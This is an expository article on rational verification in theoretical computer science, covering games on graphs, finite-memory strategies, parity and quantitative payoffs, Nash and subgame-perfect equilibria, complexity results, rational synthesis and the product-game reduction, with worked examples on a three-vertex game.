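# Rational verification: deciding whether every equilibrium of a multiplayer system meets a payoff threshold

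## Games on graphs, strategies and equilibria

Rational verification is a problem in theoretical computer science that combines formal verification with game theory. Formal verification means proving, by mathematical argument or exhaustive search, that hardware or software meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. Engineers now use it routinely on circuits and embedded controllers. It has had less success with systems that share their surroundings with other agents, such as robots, human users or software from elsewhere, because whether such a system meets its specification depends partly on what the others do. The problem in rational verification is to decide whether the specification holds, assuming that each of the other agents pursues its own goal.

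The usual method for systems that react to their surroundings treats everything outside the system as one opponent whose only aim is to break the specification. The result is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, uses a self-driving car to show the problem with this assumption. The car must above all not kill anyone and, subject to that, should bring its passenger to a destination in reasonable time. If all other drivers count as enemies, they may conspire to kill the passenger, so any car that drives fails verification and the best strategy is to stay locked in the garage.

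Other authors also object to assuming a fully hostile environment. Bruyère's 2021 survey, *Synthesis of Equilibria in Infinite-Duration Games on Graphs*, calls this assumption a "bold abstraction" in most cases. *Playing Against a Partially-Known Opponent* (2026) calls it a crude one, since it would make one robot steer deliberately into another. In *Pareto-Rational Verification*, Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines (2022) propose a more sensible requirement for the car, that it cross an intersection without accident whenever the other cars and the traffic-light system behave rationally with respect to their own objectives.

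*Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) gives a further, practical reason for reasoning from goals. Specifying every move of a human driver or a complex robot is very difficult and may be impossible, but specifying its goal is often easier. The resulting guarantee is weaker because it covers only behaviour that fits the assumed goals, so an analyst who gets a driver's goal wrong has no guarantee about that driver. The hostile model is therefore still appropriate where the system can succeed against everybody. Brice's example is a hospital lift, which should reach every requested floor even if a child keeps pressing the button for the first.

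### The game model

The game is played with a single token on a finite directed graph, which is a finite set of points (vertices) joined by arrows (edges). Formally, a game consists of a finite set Π of players, the set V of vertices, the set E of edges, a division of V into sets Vᵢ of vertices owned by player i, and a payoff function μ. For every infinite path π through the graph, μ assigns each player i a real number μᵢ(π). Every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, so the token never gets stuck.

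The token starts on an initial vertex v₀. At each step, the player who owns the token's current vertex chooses an outgoing edge, and the token moves along it. Players never move simultaneously, they all see the token's whole path so far, and the game involves no chance. The game never ends, although real machines eventually stop. Brice justifies this with the example of a hydroelectric dam that must meet every request for power. Nobody can put a useful upper bound on the number of requests in the dam's lifetime, so it is simpler to treat them as endless.

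A play is an infinite path from the initial vertex, and a history is a finite one. Brice and colleagues use a game with three vertices, a, b and c. From a the token can stay or move to b, from b it can stay or move to c, and from c it can only stay. One player owns a and c, the other owns b, and the token starts on a. There are three types of play. The token may stay on a forever, which is written a^ω, where ω means "repeated without end". It may eventually move to b and stay there, or it may continue from b to c and stay there.

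### Strategies and finite memory

A strategy for player i is a function σᵢ that takes every history ending in a vertex of player i, including histories the player does not expect to see, and returns the next vertex, which must lie at the end of an outgoing edge. In the three-vertex game, the owner of b could choose always to stay on b, to leave for c on the fourth turn there, or to stay only if the token arrived after an odd number of turns on a. A strategy profile σ contains one strategy for each player. It determines a single play, called the outcome of the profile and written ⟨σ⟩.

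A strategy in this general sense may depend on every detail of an arbitrarily long history, and no physical computer can carry out all such strategies. The simplest practical kind is the memoryless strategy, which depends only on the current vertex. Finite-memory strategies lie between these extremes. They are the strategies that can be produced by a Mealy machine, a finite automaton that reads the play vertex by vertex and outputs moves. The machine has a finite set Q of states, an initial state q₀ and a set Δ of transitions of two sorts. On a vertex u that belongs to another player, a transition (p, u, q) takes the machine from state p to state q without output. On a vertex u that belongs to the player using the machine, a transition (p, u, q, v) takes it from p to q and sends the token to v.

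A machine is deterministic if each pair of state and vertex allows exactly one transition, and it then describes exactly one strategy. A nondeterministic machine allows several transitions for some pairs and describes a set of strategies. Brice and colleagues admit both because a deterministic machine represents a program, while a nondeterministic one represents a protocol, which leaves the agent who follows it some freedom. Their example is a machine with two states, q₀ and q₁, for the owner of b. The machine switches state each time it reads a. In q₁ it always moves from b to b, and in q₀ it may move from b to either b or c. So after an odd number of turns on a, the owner of b has to stay on b for good, and after an even number the owner may stay or may leave at any moment. The owner can choose differently for each even number, so these two states describe infinitely many strategies. In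 rational verification, such a machine describes the Leader, the player who represents the system under test.

If every player follows a finite-memory strategy given by a deterministic Mealy machine, the outcome is a finite path followed by a cycle that repeats forever. There are only finitely many combinations of a token position and a state for each machine, so some combination must recur, and the play then repeats. Bruyère and others call such a play a lasso. An algorithm can store a lasso and compute its payoff, which it cannot do for an arbitrary infinite play.

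### Five kinds of payoff

The model represents the players' goals only through the payoff function. Five kinds of payoff function matter most here. In the last three, every edge carries a rational-valued reward for each player, and rₖ is the reward that player i collects on step k of the play, counting from 0.

- Parity: each vertex v has a colour κᵢ(v), a natural number, and μᵢ(π) = 1 if the smallest colour that occurs infinitely often in π is even, 0 if it is odd.
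- Quantitative reachability: player i has a set Tᵢ of target vertices, and μᵢ(π) = 1/(1 + n) if the play first meets Tᵢ after n steps, 0 if it never does.
- Mean payoff: μᵢ(π) = lim inf (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n as n grows, the long-run average reward.
- Energy: μᵢ(π) = 1 if r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ ≥ 0 for every n, and 0 if the running total ever drops below zero.
- Discounted sum: μᵢ(π) = r₀ + λr₁ + λ²r₂ + …, for a rational discount factor λ between 0 and 1.

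Parity is the least intuitive of these. In Brice's example, a robot delivers parcels from a warehouse to a castle and to a block of flats, and the castle has priority. If parcels for the castle keep arriving for ever, the robot must keep delivering them for ever. Only if they stop arriving does the same condition apply to the flats. Colours can express this ranking. A delivery at the castle gets colour 0, the arrival of a castle parcel 1, a delivery at the flats 2, the arrival of a parcel for the flats 3, and everything else 4. The robot meets its goal exactly when the smallest colour that keeps recurring is even. Among the yes-or-no goals, Bruyère concentrates on parity because every ω-regular goal (roughly, one that a finite automaton can check on an infinite sequence) reduces to it.

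Brice illustrates the other reward-based payoffs with a solar plant that makes hydrogen. The payoff is a mean payoff if only long-run average production counts, so the plant can stop for cleaning without loss. It is a discounted sum if the operator prefers hydrogen now to hydrogen later, and an energy payoff if another robot refuels from the plant's tank and the tank must never run short. The mean payoff uses the lower limit (lim inf), which always exists, because a running average may oscillate forever without converging.

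These payoffs can rank the same plays differently. In the three-vertex graph, let the loop at b have reward 1 and every other edge reward 0. One play goes from a to b at once, another first loops once on a, and both then stay on b. The mean payoff is 1 for both, because a finite delay does not change the long-run average. With λ = 1/2, the discounted sum is 1 for the first play and 1/2 for the second. If b is the target of a quantitative reachability goal, the payoffs are 1/2 and 1/3. The energy payoff is 1 for both, because no reward is negative. Parity and mean payoff are prefix-independent, meaning that no finite beginning of a play affects them, and the other three are not. Bruyère treats quantitative reachability as a cost, the number of steps n, which the player wants to minimise; maximising 1/(1 + n) expresses the same preference.

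### Nash equilibrium

Game theorists describe stable behaviour by means of equilibria. A strategy profile σ is a Nash equilibrium if no single player can gain by switching to another strategy while everyone else keeps to theirs. Write σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of all players except i. The condition is that for every player i and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ,

μᵢ(⟨σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ⟩) ≤ μᵢ(⟨σ⟩).

A strategy σ′ᵢ that violates this inequality is a profitable deviation. Bruyère compares an equilibrium to a contract that nobody wants to break as long as the others respect it. Antoine-Augustin Cournot had the idea in nineteenth-century work on economics, and John Nash gave the general definition. Nash also proved that an equilibrium exists in every game where the players choose once and simultaneously from finitely many options, if they may randomise. Nash equilibria also exist in graph games without randomness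 for the parity, mean-payoff, discounted-sum and energy payoffs that Brice studies, although Nash's theorem does not carry over directly to those games.

In the three-vertex graph, both players have the rewards above and each maximises their mean payoff. Looping forever on a or ending on c gives each player a mean payoff of 0, while looping forever on b gives each player 1. The players have no conflict of interest, so one would expect them to end on b.

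Some Nash equilibria end there, but in others the token never leaves a. For example, suppose the owner of a plans to stay on a forever, and the owner of b plans to move to c as soon as the token reaches b. The outcome is a^ω, and both players receive 0. Checking the players one at a time shows that this is a Nash equilibrium.

The owner of a can change the outcome only by moving to b at some point. The owner of b then sends the token to c, where it stays, and the owner of a still receives 0. The owner of b never gets to move along the play a^ω, so changing their strategy leaves the outcome and their payoff of 0 unchanged. Neither player therefore has a profitable deviation.

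No Nash equilibrium ends on c, because the owner of b would do better to stay on b and get 1. The Nash equilibria therefore either loop on a, with payoff 0 for both players, or end on b, with payoff 1 for both.

The bad equilibrium depends on a threat that the player making it would have no reason to carry out. If the token did reach b, the owner of b would lose by moving it to c. Game theorists call this a non-credible or empty threat. The definition of Nash equilibrium allows it because it compares payoffs only from the start of the game, and since the token never reaches b, the owner of b loses nothing by making the threat. Brice and colleagues also describe a Mealy machine for both players that loops on a and, if the token does reach b, keeps it there for one extra turn before moving it to c. This is also a Nash equilibrium with an empty threat.

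The same defect appears in protocols that one could write down in practice. Brice imagines a car park with an entrance too narrow for two cars at once, and a rule that says who goes first. To discourage queue-jumping, the protocol requires all other cars to stop for ever if anybody breaks the rule. Nobody gains by jumping the queue, so the protocol is a Nash equilibrium. But the drivers who are supposed to enforce it want to get home, so it is hard to believe that they would carry out the threat.

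### Subgame-perfect equilibrium

Reinhard Selten introduced the standard remedy in 1965. It requires the players' strategies to remain an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points that are never reached when the players follow those strategies. After a history that ends in a vertex v, the rest of the game is itself a game, called a subgame, that starts at v. The payoff of a play π in the subgame is the payoff of the whole path, which is the history followed by π. Each strategy of the original game also specifies its player's moves in the subgame. A strategy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every history, the remaining strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the subgame. The one-vertex history v₀ is one of these histories, so every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

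In the three-vertex game this condition removes every equilibrium that loops on a. The argument has two steps.

After any history that ends on b, the owner of b can get a payoff of 1 by staying there. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies after this history form a Nash equilibrium of the subgame, so they must give the owner at least 1. The owner gets 1 only if the token stays on b for ever, because the token cannot return once it has moved to c. So whenever the token reaches b in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, it stays there.

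At the start of the game, the owner of a can move to b, which by the first step of the argument gives that player a payoff of 1. Since the whole profile is a Nash equilibrium, its outcome must also give the owner of a at least 1. Looping on a forever gives 0, so the token must eventually leave a and end on b. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium therefore gives both players a payoff of exactly 1.

The equilibria still differ in how long the token waits on a, since a finite wait does not change the mean payoff. The choice of equilibrium notion can nevertheless change whether a system meets its specification. If the specification requires the owner of a to receive more than 1/2, every subgame-perfect equilibrium satisfies it, but some Nash equilibria do not.

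Subgame perfection allows a threat if the player making it would lose nothing by carrying it out. If the loop on c paid the owner of b 1 instead of 0, and everything else stayed the same, the owner of b would be indifferent between staying on b and moving to c, so the plan to move to c would remain optimal in every subgame. The owner of a would then gain nothing by going to b, so changing this one payoff would make the bad outcome, looping on a, the result of a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

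Because games on graphs unfold move by move, most recent work treats subgame perfection as the better model of rational behaviour in them. *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (2026) cites non-credible threats as the reason for studying it. However, algorithms are harder to find for this stronger notion, and some mean-payoff games have no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

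### Complexity and enumerability

A decision problem is a question with a yes-or-no answer about any input of a given kind, for instance "does this game have a Nash equilibrium that gives each player a payoff within a given interval?" Computer scientists measure the resources needed to answer it against the size of the input, which is the number of bits needed to write the game down. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For example, Brice and colleagues show that one can check in polynomial time whether the strategy profile of a given Mealy machine is a Nash equilibrium of a parity game.

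NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true, where the assignment itself is the proof. Deciding whether a game has a Nash equilibrium with payoffs in given intervals is in NP for parity games and for mean-payoff games.

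The class coNP contains the problems whose no-answers have short proofs. One example is deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment, because a single assignment that makes it false proves the answer is no. Another is deciding whether every Nash equilibrium of a mean-payoff game gives a particular player a payoff above t, because a short proof that one equilibrium gives that player t or less is enough for a no. Questions about all equilibria tend to have this form.

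PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and coNP. Brihaye, Bruyère and their colleagues showed that PSPACE also contains the problem of deciding whether a quantitative reachability game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with payoffs in given intervals.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and an algorithm can translate every other problem in the class into it in polynomial time. Complete problems are therefore among the hardest in their class. The formula problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists. All the game problems just placed in NP, coNP and PSPACE are complete for those classes. As Brice points out, completeness is only a partial guide to difficulty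 in practice, where people often run exponential-time algorithms without trouble.

A problem is undecidable, and so outside all of these classes, if no algorithm answers it correctly on every input, however much time and memory it uses. The standard example is deciding whether a given program eventually halts. This problem remains undecidable for two-counter machines, which are programs that can only add to, subtract from and test two numbers.

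Undecidable problems can differ in which answers a procedure can confirm. A problem is recursively enumerable (RE) if some procedure confirms every yes-instance in finite time, though it may run for ever on a no-instance. The halting problem is RE because running a program that halts will confirm that it does. A problem is co-recursively enumerable (co-RE) if some procedure confirms every no-instance in finite time, though it may run for ever on a yes-instance. Deciding whether a program runs for ever is co-RE because running the program will reveal any no-instance when it halts.

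The problem of whether every Nash equilibrium of an energy game gives a particular player a payoff above t is undecidable but co-RE. For discounted sums the same problem is RE, and nobody knows whether it is decidable. Any problem that is both RE and co-RE is decidable, because one can run the procedure that confirms yes-answers alongside the one that confirms no-answers until one of them stops. The energy-game problem is therefore not RE, so no procedure can confirm all of its yes-answers.

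## What rational verification asks

A rational verification problem consists of a game on a graph, a Mealy machine that describes how Leader plays, and a rational number t, the threshold. The question is whether Leader's payoff exceeds t whenever Leader follows the machine and the other players respond rationally.

Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification for Nash and Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, define a rational response as an equilibrium among the players other than Leader. A strategy profile σ is a Leader-fixed Nash equilibrium if no player other than Leader has a profitable deviation. Leader may well have one. A profile is a Leader-fixed subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every history compatible with Leader's strategy, the remaining strategies form a Leader-fixed Nash equilibrium of the subgame. Histories in which Leader departs from that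 strategy do not matter, because the system cannot produce them. The decision problem is then:

> Given a game, a Mealy machine M for Leader and a threshold t, is Leader's payoff μ_L(⟨σ⟩) greater than t in every Leader-fixed equilibrium σ whose Leader strategy fits M?

Here μ_L is Leader's payoff, and a strategy fits M if M can produce it. For yes-or-no payoffs such as parity, setting t = 0 means checking whether Leader wins against every rational response. The inequality is strict, so the answer is no if even one equilibrium gives Leader exactly t. Each kind of payoff gives two problems, one for Nash equilibria and one for subgame-perfect equilibria. A strategy with no rational response passes automatically, which can happen with subgame-perfect equilibria in mean-payoff games.

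Leader is exempt from the equilibrium condition because a program runs its code even when another move would serve its specification better. In the three-vertex game with mean payoffs, if Leader owns b and its program always moves the token from b to c, the owner of a gets 0 whatever happens. Every strategy of that player is then a rational response, including one that moves to b at once, after which the token ends on c and Leader gets 0. No ordinary Nash equilibrium ends on c, but a verifier has to count this play because the program would produce it, so the program fails for t = 0.

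A program that always stays on b passes for every t below 1. The player who owns a can get a payoff of 1 by moving to b, so that player must get 1 in every rational response. This happens only if the token ends on b, where Leader also gets 1.

### Programs and protocols

If the Mealy machine is deterministic, only one strategy fits it, and the problem is to decide whether a single program is correct. If the machine is nondeterministic, the answer is yes only if every strategy that fits it passes. Bruyère and Raskin (2024), in *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*, call this second problem universal verification and treat the machine as a set of possible implementations. An engineer who publishes a protocol needs this kind of answer because other people will make the choices it leaves open.

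The two-state machine described earlier for Leader, who owns b, is an example. It allows a move to c only after an even number of turns on a, and it passes for every t below 1. When the game starts, the token has spent one turn on a, so if the owner of a moves to b immediately, Leader has to stay there. The owner of a can therefore secure a payoff of 1 against every strategy that fits the machine, and only plays that end on b give that player a payoff that high.

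Without the restriction, the machine has one state and always allows both moves from b. It therefore allows the strategy that always moves to c, which fails for t = 0. The whole protocol then fails, because the other players respond to the particular strategy Leader follows, as if they knew it, and every strategy the protocol allows must pass. For parity, mean-payoff, discounted-sum and energy payoffs, the nondeterministic problem is no harder than the deterministic one, up to a polynomial factor, because of a construction called the product game.

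### Neighbouring problems

Several other problems use the same ingredients. They differ in what the analyst supplies and in which behaviour counts.

| Problem | Input | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | a system and a property | Does every run of the system have the property? |
| Zero-sum verification | a game, a strategy for Leader, t | Does every response pay Leader more than t? |
| Equilibrium check | a game and a strategy for every player | Is this profile an equilibrium? |
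| Rational verification | a game, a machine for Leader, t | Does every rational response to every strategy that fits the machine pay Leader more than t? |
| Cooperative rational synthesis | a game, t | Does some Leader strategy have a rational response that pays Leader more than t? |
| Non-cooperative rational synthesis | a game, t | Is there a Leader strategy to which every rational response pays Leader more than t? |

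Model checking is a method of formal verification in which an engineer models a system as a finite graph of states and writes a property as a formula of temporal logic, a language for statements such as "every request eventually gets an answer". An algorithm then decides whether the property holds. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, describe rational verification as the natural counterpart of model checking for systems of several agents. It takes account of the agents' preferences, which model checking cannot express. In the three-vertex game, a model checker would reject the property "the token eventually reaches b" because the token can stay on a for ever, but the token does reach b in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

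Zero-sum verification, which assumes the rest of the world is hostile, is a special case of rational verification. If every player except Leader has a constant payoff, no deviation is profitable, so every response is rational and Leader's strategy passes only if it earns more than t against all behaviour. For yes-or-no goals, one can also model the environment as a single player who wins exactly when Leader loses. If some play compatible with Leader's strategy makes Leader lose, the rational responses are those that produce such a play.

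A strategy that passes zero-sum verification also passes rational verification, because zero-sum verification covers every response, including the rational ones. The converse is false. The program that always stays on b passes against a rational owner of a, but a hostile owner would keep the token on a forever and leave Leader with a payoff of 0. A rational owner would not do this because it means giving up a payoff of 1.

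Checking an equilibrium is a simpler task than rational verification. The analyst writes down every player's strategy, and the algorithm only has to look for profitable deviations. In rational verification, the analyst knows Leader's strategies and the other players' goals, and the algorithm has to consider infinitely many possible responses. If a profile passes the check for Leader-fixed equilibria and gives Leader a payoff of t or less, it is a counterexample, and the answer to the verification problem is no.

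### Rational synthesis

Synthesis means constructing a system automatically from its specification, instead of checking an existing one. *Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) introduced the form that assumes the agents are rational. In its example, two agents share files. Each agent's goal is to download infinitely often, and neither gains by uploading, but an agent can download only while the other uploads. Agent 0 cannot guarantee its goal against a hostile partner, who would never upload.

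Suppose, however, that agent 0 always tries to download, uploads at the first step and from then on copies what agent 1 did at the step before. This is the strategy known as tit for tat. Agent 1 can now download infinitely often only by uploading infinitely often, and then agent 0 reaches its goal too. Since agent 1 can reach its own goal this way, every Nash response does so. Tit for tat therefore passes Nash rational verification although it fails zero-sum verification. (The two agents act at the same time here, unlike the players of a token game, but the definitions carry over.)

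Fisman and colleagues ask for a strategy for the system and one for each agent, such that the resulting play satisfies the system's specification and the agents' strategies form an equilibrium once the system is in place. The synthesis algorithm thus chooses the equilibrium, proposing to each agent a strategy that the agent has no reason to abandon.

Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2016), in *Synthesis with rational environments*, object that it is often too optimistic to assume that agents will follow a proposed equilibrium. The agents may choose another equilibrium that is just as good for them, and sometimes the designer cannot communicate a proposal. Kupferman and colleagues therefore look for a strategy for the system alone that succeeds in every equilibrium the agents might reach. *The Complexity of Concurrent Rational Synthesis* (2017) calls the two versions optimistic and pessimistic,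 but they are more commonly called cooperative and non-cooperative. Brice points out that the non-cooperative version adapts the Stackelberg game, an older model from economics in which a leader commits to a strategy and the others respond to it.

Rational verification takes the pessimistic view, requiring every equilibrium to meet the payoff threshold. *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives* (Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the simpler problem of checking that a given strategy solves non-cooperative synthesis.

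An example from Bruyère and Raskin shows how the questions can have different answers. The token starts on v₀, and player 1 moves it to v₁ or v₂. The system moves it from v₁ to v₂ or v₃, and player 2 moves it from v₂ to v₄ or v₅. The token stops when it reaches v₃, v₄ or v₅. Each player, including the system, tries to get the token to one of its own targets in as few steps as possible. The system's targets are v₃ and v₄, player 1's are v₃ and v₅, and player 2's are v₁ and v₄.

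Suppose the system always moves from v₁ to v₂. In every Nash response, player 2 plans to move from v₂ to v₄. If player 2 planned to move to v₅ instead, player 1 would want to go straight to v₂, the quickest way to v₅, and player 2 would then do better by switching to v₄. When player 2 plans to move to v₄, player 1 reaches no target by either route and is indifferent between them. The system therefore reaches v₄ after two steps in one response and after three in another. Its strategy passes verification if the specification allows three steps and fails if it allows only two.

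If the system instead moves from v₁ to v₃, every Nash response takes the token through v₁ to v₃ in two steps. This strategy therefore passes with a limit of two and solves non-cooperative synthesis for that limit. Cooperative synthesis would also accept the first strategy, because one rational response to it takes only two steps. The first strategy is good enough only if someone can get player 1 to choose the shorter route.

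### The same name without a Leader

Before researchers turned to equilibria, early work on synthesis relaxed the hostile model by adding assumptions about the environment to the specification, according to Fisman and colleagues. Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger were the first to model the environment's rationality with game theory in synthesis from temporal logic, in a setting with exactly three players, one of them a fair scheduler. Others used Nash equilibria to verify particular applications, such as fair exchange protocols, without a general framework.

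Michael Wooldridge's group at Oxford adopted "rational verification" as the name of a research programme. In the 2016 paper *Rational Verification*, Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues defined it as the problem of checking whether a temporal-logic formula holds in some or all equilibrium computations of a multi-agent system. *From Model Checking to Equilibrium Checking* calls the same line of work "equilibrium checking".

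Later papers from the group often use the term for only one half of that definition. In *Iterated Boolean Games for Rational Verification*, Gao, Gutierrez and Wooldridge ask whether some Nash equilibrium satisfies the property, a problem Gutierrez and colleagues call E-Nash. A-Nash is the problem of deciding whether all Nash equilibria satisfy it. An algorithm for either problem solves the other, because all equilibria satisfy a formula exactly when none satisfies its negation. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) reduces both verification and synthesis to a third problem, Non-Emptiness, which is deciding whether a game has any Nash equilibrium.

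None of these problems has a Leader. Every component is a player with a goal, and in an equilibrium none of them can gain by deviating. This suits an analyst who wants to predict how a population of agents will behave, but it is less useful to a programmer because it excludes any play in which their program acts against its own interest. In the three-vertex game, A-Nash excludes the plays that end on c, even if the owner of b is a program that always moves there. Brice and colleagues show that the versions with and without a Leader translate into each other, but the translation requires building the program into the graph.

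### How the equilibrium notion changes the verdict

We can state the requirement that the owner of b in the three-vertex game always gets more than 0 as a rational verification problem. We add a Leader who owns no vertex and always gets the same payoff as the owner of b, and we set t = 0. Leader has nothing to decide, so the Leader-fixed equilibria are the equilibria between the owners of a and b. The requirement holds for subgame-perfect equilibria, which all end on b, but fails for Nash equilibria because some of them loop on a.

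If the owner of b is instead Leader and follows the one-state machine that allows both moves, the answer is no under both notions. Moving to c is now part of Leader's program, so the owner of a has to take it as given, and staying on a forever is a rational response even in the subgame-perfect sense.

Every Leader-fixed subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Leader-fixed Nash equilibrium. Nash verification is therefore the stricter test, and any system that passes it also passes subgame-perfect verification with the same threshold. The debate over which notion to use is about which error matters more. Nash verification may reject a good system because of a threat that nobody would carry out, whereas subgame-perfect verification may accept a system that fails when somebody does carry out such a threat.

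### The case for Nash equilibrium

Fisman and colleagues compare both notions with a third, the dominant strategy, which is at least as good for its agent as any alternative, whatever the others do. An agent can choose it without any beliefs about the other agents, which makes this the most convincing kind of prediction. However, many games have no solution in dominant strategies, and Nash equilibria exist in many more games.

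The drawback is that each player has to rely on the others to keep to their strategies. Fisman and colleagues argue that this is sometimes reasonable, citing technical standards published by bodies such as the IEEE, the engineers' association. A programmer who implements a standard normally assumes that the program will interact with others that implement it too. If the standard is a Nash equilibrium, the programmer has no incentive to depart from it.

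Bruyère and Raskin study only Nash equilibria because they consider this simpler notion the right first step in quantitative games, where researchers have few results of any kind.

### The case for subgame-perfect equilibrium

Nash's definition suits games in which players choose without knowing each other's choices, but in a game on a graph they see every move. Fisman and colleagues illustrate the difference with the ultimatum game. Player 1 proposes to keep a share x between 0 and 1, and player 2 accepts or rejects. If player 2 accepts, player 1 gets x and player 2 gets 1 − x. Otherwise both get nothing.

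Suppose player 1 always demands everything and player 2 always rejects. Player 1 cannot gain by asking for less, because player 2 would reject that too. Player 2 cannot gain by accepting, because the offer leaves player 2 nothing. This is a Nash equilibrium, and both players get 0. But if player 1 demanded some x < 1, player 2 would lose 1 − x by rejecting, so player 1 has no reason to believe that player 2 would reject. Subgame perfection therefore rules out this equilibrium.

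The objection applies only to players who can reconsider. If player 2 is Leader, and the program accepts x up to 0.1 and rejects anything higher, the threat to reject works because the program carries it out. Player 1 can do no better than ask for 0.1, which leaves Leader with 0.9.

Brice gives a more practical example. Two people decide, one after the other, whether to sign a document, and both earn money if and only if both sign. If each refuses to sign whatever the other does, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so a verifier that relies on Nash equilibria would report that the document might stay unsigned. But both sign in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

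### Objections to subgame perfection

One practical objection to subgame-perfect equilibria is that algorithms for them are harder to find, partly because backward induction does not apply directly to games that never end. In a finite game, one can work out the best choice at the last move, then at the move before it, and so on to the start. Bruyère and colleagues note that a game that never ends has no last move to begin from. For quantitative reachability, the cooperative synthesis problem is NP-complete with Nash equilibria and PSPACE-complete with subgame-perfect equilibria.

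Another objection to subgame perfection is that it requires players to expect rational behaviour from one another after every history, including those that only a mistake could have produced. A driver who has just seen another car run a red light must still assume that its driver will act rationally from then on. This may be acceptable for software that follows its goals reliably, but it is a strong assumption about people. A verifier who doubts it has a reason to prefer the stricter Nash test.

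Both notions also consider only one deviating player at a time, so an equilibrium may collapse if two agents change their strategies together. Kupferman and colleagues respond with a version of rational synthesis in which agents form coalitions. Bruyère and Raskin also study an environment whose members cooperate fully and settle on a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning that no other outcome is better for some members without being worse for others.

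The other weakness comes from yes-or-no goals. Kupferman and colleagues observe that an agent who cannot reach its goal has no incentive to follow any particular strategy, since its payoff is 0 whatever it does. If a driver's only goal is to arrive, for example, a driver who can no longer arrive counts as rational even when ramming Leader's car. Kupferman and colleagues propose giving each agent several goals and a function that assigns a number to each combination of goals achieved, so that an agent who has lost one goal still has reason to pursue the others. This helps only if the analyst has listed the goals that still matter to the agent after the main one has failed.

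## Reducing rational verification to a question about all equilibria

Rational verification is awkward to solve directly because its input contains two graphs, the game and Leader's Mealy machine. Brice and colleagues therefore translate it into a problem with one graph and no Leader, which they call the universal threshold problem:

> Given a game, a player i and a rational number t, does every equilibrium σ give player i a payoff μᵢ(⟨σ⟩) greater than t?

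Like rational verification, the universal threshold problem has one version for Nash equilibria and one for subgame-perfect equilibria. Brice and colleagues show that rational verification, its deterministic form and the universal threshold problem can each be translated into the others in polynomial time. An efficient algorithm for any of them would therefore solve the other two efficiently, and a proof that one is undecidable applies to all three.

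A cycle of three reductions proves this. Deterministic rational verification reduces immediately to the general problem, because a deterministic machine is a special case of a Mealy machine. The universal threshold problem reduces to deterministic rational verification by adding a Leader who does nothing. The difficult step is using the product game to reduce general rational verification to the universal threshold problem.

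### Adding a Leader who does nothing

An instance of the universal threshold problem consists of a game, a player i and a threshold t. As with the owner of b in the three-vertex game, we add a Leader who owns no vertex and has the same colours or rewards as player i, so the two always get the same payoff. Leader's machine has a single state and never outputs a move.

Leader has nothing to decide, so the Leader-fixed equilibria of the new game are the equilibria of the original game. Leader's payoff exceeds t exactly when player i's does, so the two problems have the same answer.

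This translation uses the simplest possible machine, one that does nothing. Rational verification is therefore as hard for this machine as it is in general, and the difficulty comes from the other players' equilibria.

### Building the product game

The product game includes the state of Leader's machine in the token's position, so the graph restricts Leader to moves the machine allows. It has two kinds of vertex. A pair (u, p) means the token is on u and the machine is in state p but has not yet read u. A triple (u, p, q) means the machine has read u and is passing from state p to state q. The play starts on (v₀, q₀), where v₀ is the original initial vertex and q₀ is the machine's initial state.

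Each move of the original game takes two steps in the product game:

1. From (u, p) there is an edge to (u, p, q) for every state q that the machine can enter when it reads u in state p.
2. From (u, p, q) the token moves to some (v, q). If u belongs to a player other than Leader, v can be the end of any edge that leaves u in the original game. If u belongs to Leader, v has to be a move that the machine can output as it passes from p to q.

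Each player i other than Leader keeps their choices, and so owns the triples (u, p, q) in which u is one of i's vertices. Leader owns no vertices. A new player, Demon, owns all the pairs and the triples in which u belongs to Leader. Demon makes every choice that the machine leaves open, both the next state and the move. If the machine is deterministic, each of Demon's vertices has only one outgoing edge.

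Deleting the machine states and repeated vertices from a play leaves a play of the original game. Leader and the other players get their payoffs from that play, and Demon always gets 0. Brice explains the name by pointing out that Demon may choose the strategy that breaks the specification. Demon has no reason to choose or avoid that strategy.

With |V| vertices and |Q| states, there are at most |V|·|Q| pairs and |V|·|Q|² triples, so an algorithm can build the product game in polynomial time. The algorithm can omit triples that match no transition of the machine, because they are unreachable.

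### The three-vertex game with a two-state protocol

In the three-vertex game with mean payoffs, suppose again that Leader owns b and follows the two-state protocol, which allows a move to c only in state q₀. The product game has ten reachable vertices:

| Vertex | Who moves | Next vertex |
|---|---|---|
| (a, q₀) | Demon | (a, q₀, q₁) |
| (a, q₀, q₁) | owner of a | (a, q₁) or (b, q₁) |
| (a, q₁) | Demon | (a, q₁, q₀) |
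| (a, q₁, q₀) | owner of a | (a, q₀) or (b, q₀) |
| (b, q₁) | Demon | (b, q₁, q₁) |
| (b, q₁, q₁) | Demon | (b, q₁) |
| (b, q₀) | Demon | (b, q₀, q₀) |
| (b, q₀, q₀) | Demon | (b, q₀) or (c, q₀) |
| (c, q₀) | Demon | (c, q₀, q₀) |
| (c, q₀, q₀) | owner of a | (c, q₀) |

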